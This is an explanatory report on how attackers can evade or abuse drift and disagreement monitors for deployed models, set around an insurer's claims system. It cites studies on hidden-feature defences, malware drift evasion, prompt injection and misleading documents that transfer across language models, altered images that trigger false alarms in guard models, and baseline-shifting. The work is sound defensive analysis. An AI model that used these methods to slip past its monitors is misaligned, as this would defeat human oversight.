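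Sethi and Kantardzic also tested artificial streams with fewer attacks, where it is hard to find enough malicious inputs to retrain on. Up to half of the inputs they had labelled came from those on which the two models disagreed. When 5% of inputs were malicious and the experts could label only 25 after an alarm, 48% of the labelled inputs were malicious, compared with 4% under random selection. The F1 score over the stream was 0.84 rather than 0.66.

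Hiding features also makes the public model less accurate. When two models each had half the features, the weaker one was 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a model with all of them, across five security datasets. The largest drop, from 96.3% to 92.1% on web pages, more than doubled the number of mistakes. An operator can hide fewer features, but when Sethi and Kantardzic hid 10% of them, false alarms appeared on two of four datasets. They recommend hiding 25% to 50%.

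### If the attacker discovers the hidden model

An attacker who can see the hidden model's answers can look for malicious inputs that both models accept, and disagreement will then stay normal throughout the attack. Sethi and Kantardzic didn't test this attack. Retraining might not help the operator recover either, because the malicious inputs could look just like legitimate ones in every feature the operator records.

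*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) cites Kerckhoffs's principle that a defender should assume the attacker knows the system. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that Predict-Detect respects this principle because the attacker can know which features exist without knowing how much the hidden ones matter. But the importance of those features is then a secret that is much harder to replace than a password, because the defender needs another set of features that predicts nearly as well. The web-page features could form only three separate sets that each gave accuracy within 10% of the full model's, though the features of two spam datasets could form ten.

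The attacker can learn about the hidden model without stealing it. Each time the operator forms new feature sets, some hidden features move to the public model, where the attacker can probe them. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that an attacker could combine what it learns over several rounds, although they found no documented case. The attacker can also learn from the operator's reactions. If the insurer takes an extra week to pay every disputed claim, the delay reveals the hidden model's output. The insurer could obscure this by delaying some undisputed claims at random, but honest customers would then wait longer for their money.

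Some attackers already know what legitimate inputs look like. A garage that has sent the insurer hundreds of honest bills can copy all their features, including ones it has no reason to think important. In the two-feature example, it would submit (1, 1) without probing.

### Attacks on other drift detectors

Two studies from 2026 tested whether altered malware can fool a classifier without looking unusual to a drift detector. Neither used disagreement between deployed models, so they are only indirect evidence about this signal.

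*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies an attacker who knows 10% of the training data and uses it to build substitute models. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the altered file harmless and the detector doesn't rank it among the 500 most unusual files, which analysts inspect. On one dataset, larger alterations raised the success rate against the classifier alone from 78% to 100%. But with the CADE detector, larger alterations could lower the overall success rate, because the files no longer resembled anything in the training data. Large alterations designed to fool a substitute classifier worked better against Transcendent, a detector that uses distance from a decision boundary. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use may therefore choose the wrong kind of alteration.

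*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tests an attacker that has full access to the classifier and tries both to evade it and to limit the visible drift. When the attacker didn't try to limit drift, one attack got 72% of the malware past the classifier and shifted the classifier's output by 0.51 on the population stability index, where 0 means no change. One way of limiting the drift reduced the shift to 0.38 and the success rate to 53%. Another reduced the shift to 0.08, but only 3% of the malware got through.

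In these tests, the attacker couldn't achieve both a high success rate and little drift. However, Acharya and Zhang compared altered malware with unaltered malware. An operator sees malware mixed with harmless files and doesn't know which is which, so the same attack would shift the operator's overall figures less.

### Attacks that fool several language models

With language models, the attacker may be able to test inputs on the deployed model but not on the reference model. Whether disagreement rises then depends on how well the attack transfers, meaning how often an input made to fool the deployed model also fools the reference model.

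Some attacks tuned on one developer's model rarely work on another's. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Researchers tuned the hidden text on a small Qwen model and tried it on seven others. It worked roughly 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, one version worked 7.7% of the time.

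Other attacks transfer well. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), misleading documents made with Llama-2-7B caused failures without an outright refusal in 67% of cases on GPT-4.1 mini and 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *SEAL* (2026) reports that attacks built with small open models against agents' tools still worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) finds transfer rates from 5% to over 87% for programming requests that push models into writing insecure code. Requests that forced a trade-off transferred best, and those that relied on style constraints worst.

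A plausible reading is that material exploiting a weakness the models share, such as trouble with conflicting sources, transfers well between them, while text tuned to one model's quirks does not. The forged invoices that fooled both claims models exploited a shared weakness.

Suppose 3% of 5,000 requests come from an attack that fools the deployed model 90% of the time, independently of whether it fools a second model. The two models normally disagree on 6% of requests.

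| How often the attack fools the reference model | Disagreement on attacked requests | Rise in the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 1.8 points |
| 70% | 34% | 0.8 points |

With the alarm set at 7%, the insurer would detect the attack in the first two cases and miss it in the third. No published study appears to have measured disagreement between language models during such an attack.

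### False alarms and forced responses

An attacker can cause false alarms through other people's requests. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made invisible changes to harmless pictures so that guard models, which screen requests before they reach the main model, would flag the pictures as unsafe. The attacker posts the pictures online, and innocent users download them and include them in requests. The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on four guard models, even though the attacker didn't know what the users would ask. It required full access to the guard models, which is realistic when their weights are public.

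An attacker could use the same method to raise disagreement by altering pictures in a way that affects only one of two models. The insurer would see more disputed claims from honest, unconnected customers. According to *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), frequent alerts lead engineers to ignore or disable monitoring, so an attacker could set off several false alarms before the real attack.

False alarms do more damage if the operator responds automatically. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes attackers who imitate a change so that a model adapts to false data. The imitation can also interfere with how the model adapts to a real change, or use up the budget for labels.

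One study tested five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams. Performance was acceptable when 5% or 10% of inputs had false labels, but it often approached random guessing at higher rates, up to 25%. The study also inserted up to 100 bursts of 250 artificial inputs that formed a coherent but false pattern. Classifiers using any of the five detectors then did worse than guessing.

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector, which learns to reconstruct recent inputs and ignores those that look corrupted, did best on all 12 streams. Their main robustness score is hard to interpret because the formula measures a loss but they treat higher values as better, though the accuracy results also favour their detector. The experiments show that retraining on suspicious data is dangerous. Two frozen models don't learn from live traffic, so these attacks can't corrupt them unless the operator retrains them.

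Switching to a fallback model carries a similar risk. If the insurer returns to an older model after every alarm, a fraud ring that knows how to fool the older model can trigger the switch by submitting 54 disputed claims. A safer first response is to label a small sample of claims and check whether the deployed model is making more mistakes.

### Shifting the baseline

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows which changes can escape a detector that compares two periods. It covers changes in the data, but the same reasoning applies to a disagreement rate because the rate is an average over a period.

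Suppose the insurer checks every day whether average disagreement over the last seven days differs from the average over the seven days before. A fraud ring submits all its claims on Mondays. From its third week on, both periods contain one Monday's worth of fraud, so the averages match. The insurer could notice the change only at the start, and the ring can make that harder by starting small.

A fixed baseline from before the fraud gives the ring fewer ways to hide it. Apart from random variation, this baseline misses only patterns that repeat with the length of the period being compared and have the same average as the baseline. To stay hidden, the ring would have to offset its extra disagreements on Mondays with fewer on other days. Hinder and colleagues' experiments matched their predictions in all but one case.

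Their theory assumes enough data to detect any difference, however small. With limited data, an attacker can also raise the disagreement rate slowly, and a rolling baseline may never detect the change. At 5,000 claims a week, if each week had ten more disputed claims than the last, the rate would rise from 6% to 10% in 20 weeks.

### Defences and their costs

The insurer should hide the reference model's answers and, if possible, its identity, to make it harder for an attacker to test inputs on both models. Using a reference model from another developer protects against attacks that don't transfer between the two models, but *Beyond Explicit Refusals* and *SEAL* show that it doesn't guarantee protection. Information that the attacker can't see or change, such as payment records from other garages, may protect better, but withholding it from the deployed model would make that model less accurate.

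Rotating the reference models forces an attacker to fool several of them. Sethi and colleagues describe systems that choose one of several classifiers at random for each input, but warn that they can still leak enough information for an attacker to imitate legitimate inputs. Hidden reference models should leak less, because customers never see their answers. If the insurer sends each claim to one of five reference models, each model needs its own baseline and receives only 1,000 claims a week. With so few claims, the alarm level for each model has to rise from about 7% to 8.3%, if each normally disagrees with the deployed model on 6% of claims.

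A fixed baseline prevents an attacker from gradually making high disagreement look normal, but it causes more false alarms as the insurer's business changes. Hinder and colleagues show that combining detectors helps, because a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. In one of their tests, a detector with a fixed baseline of 100 inputs missed a repeating pattern that one with a baseline of 150 detected. The insurer could keep both a fixed and a rolling baseline, and have a person review every update to the fixed one.

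Limiting how much each customer can add to the statistic makes false alarms harder to cause. If each policyholder can add at most one disputed claim a week, the ring needs 54 policies instead of one. The limit could also hide a real fault that affects a single large customer, so the insurer should also keep the rate without the limit. The limit wouldn't stop altered pictures that reach the insurer through many honest customers. The insurer could detect those by checking whether the disputed claims share a picture or come from the same garage.

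None of these measures helps once an attack fools every model in use, so the insurer still needs random audits by investigators who can recognize the fraud. If 3% of claims belong to the attack, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 1%, the chance is 63%. The insurer has to pay for those 100 investigations every week, even when nothing is wrong. It should also choose the claims in a way the ring can't predict.
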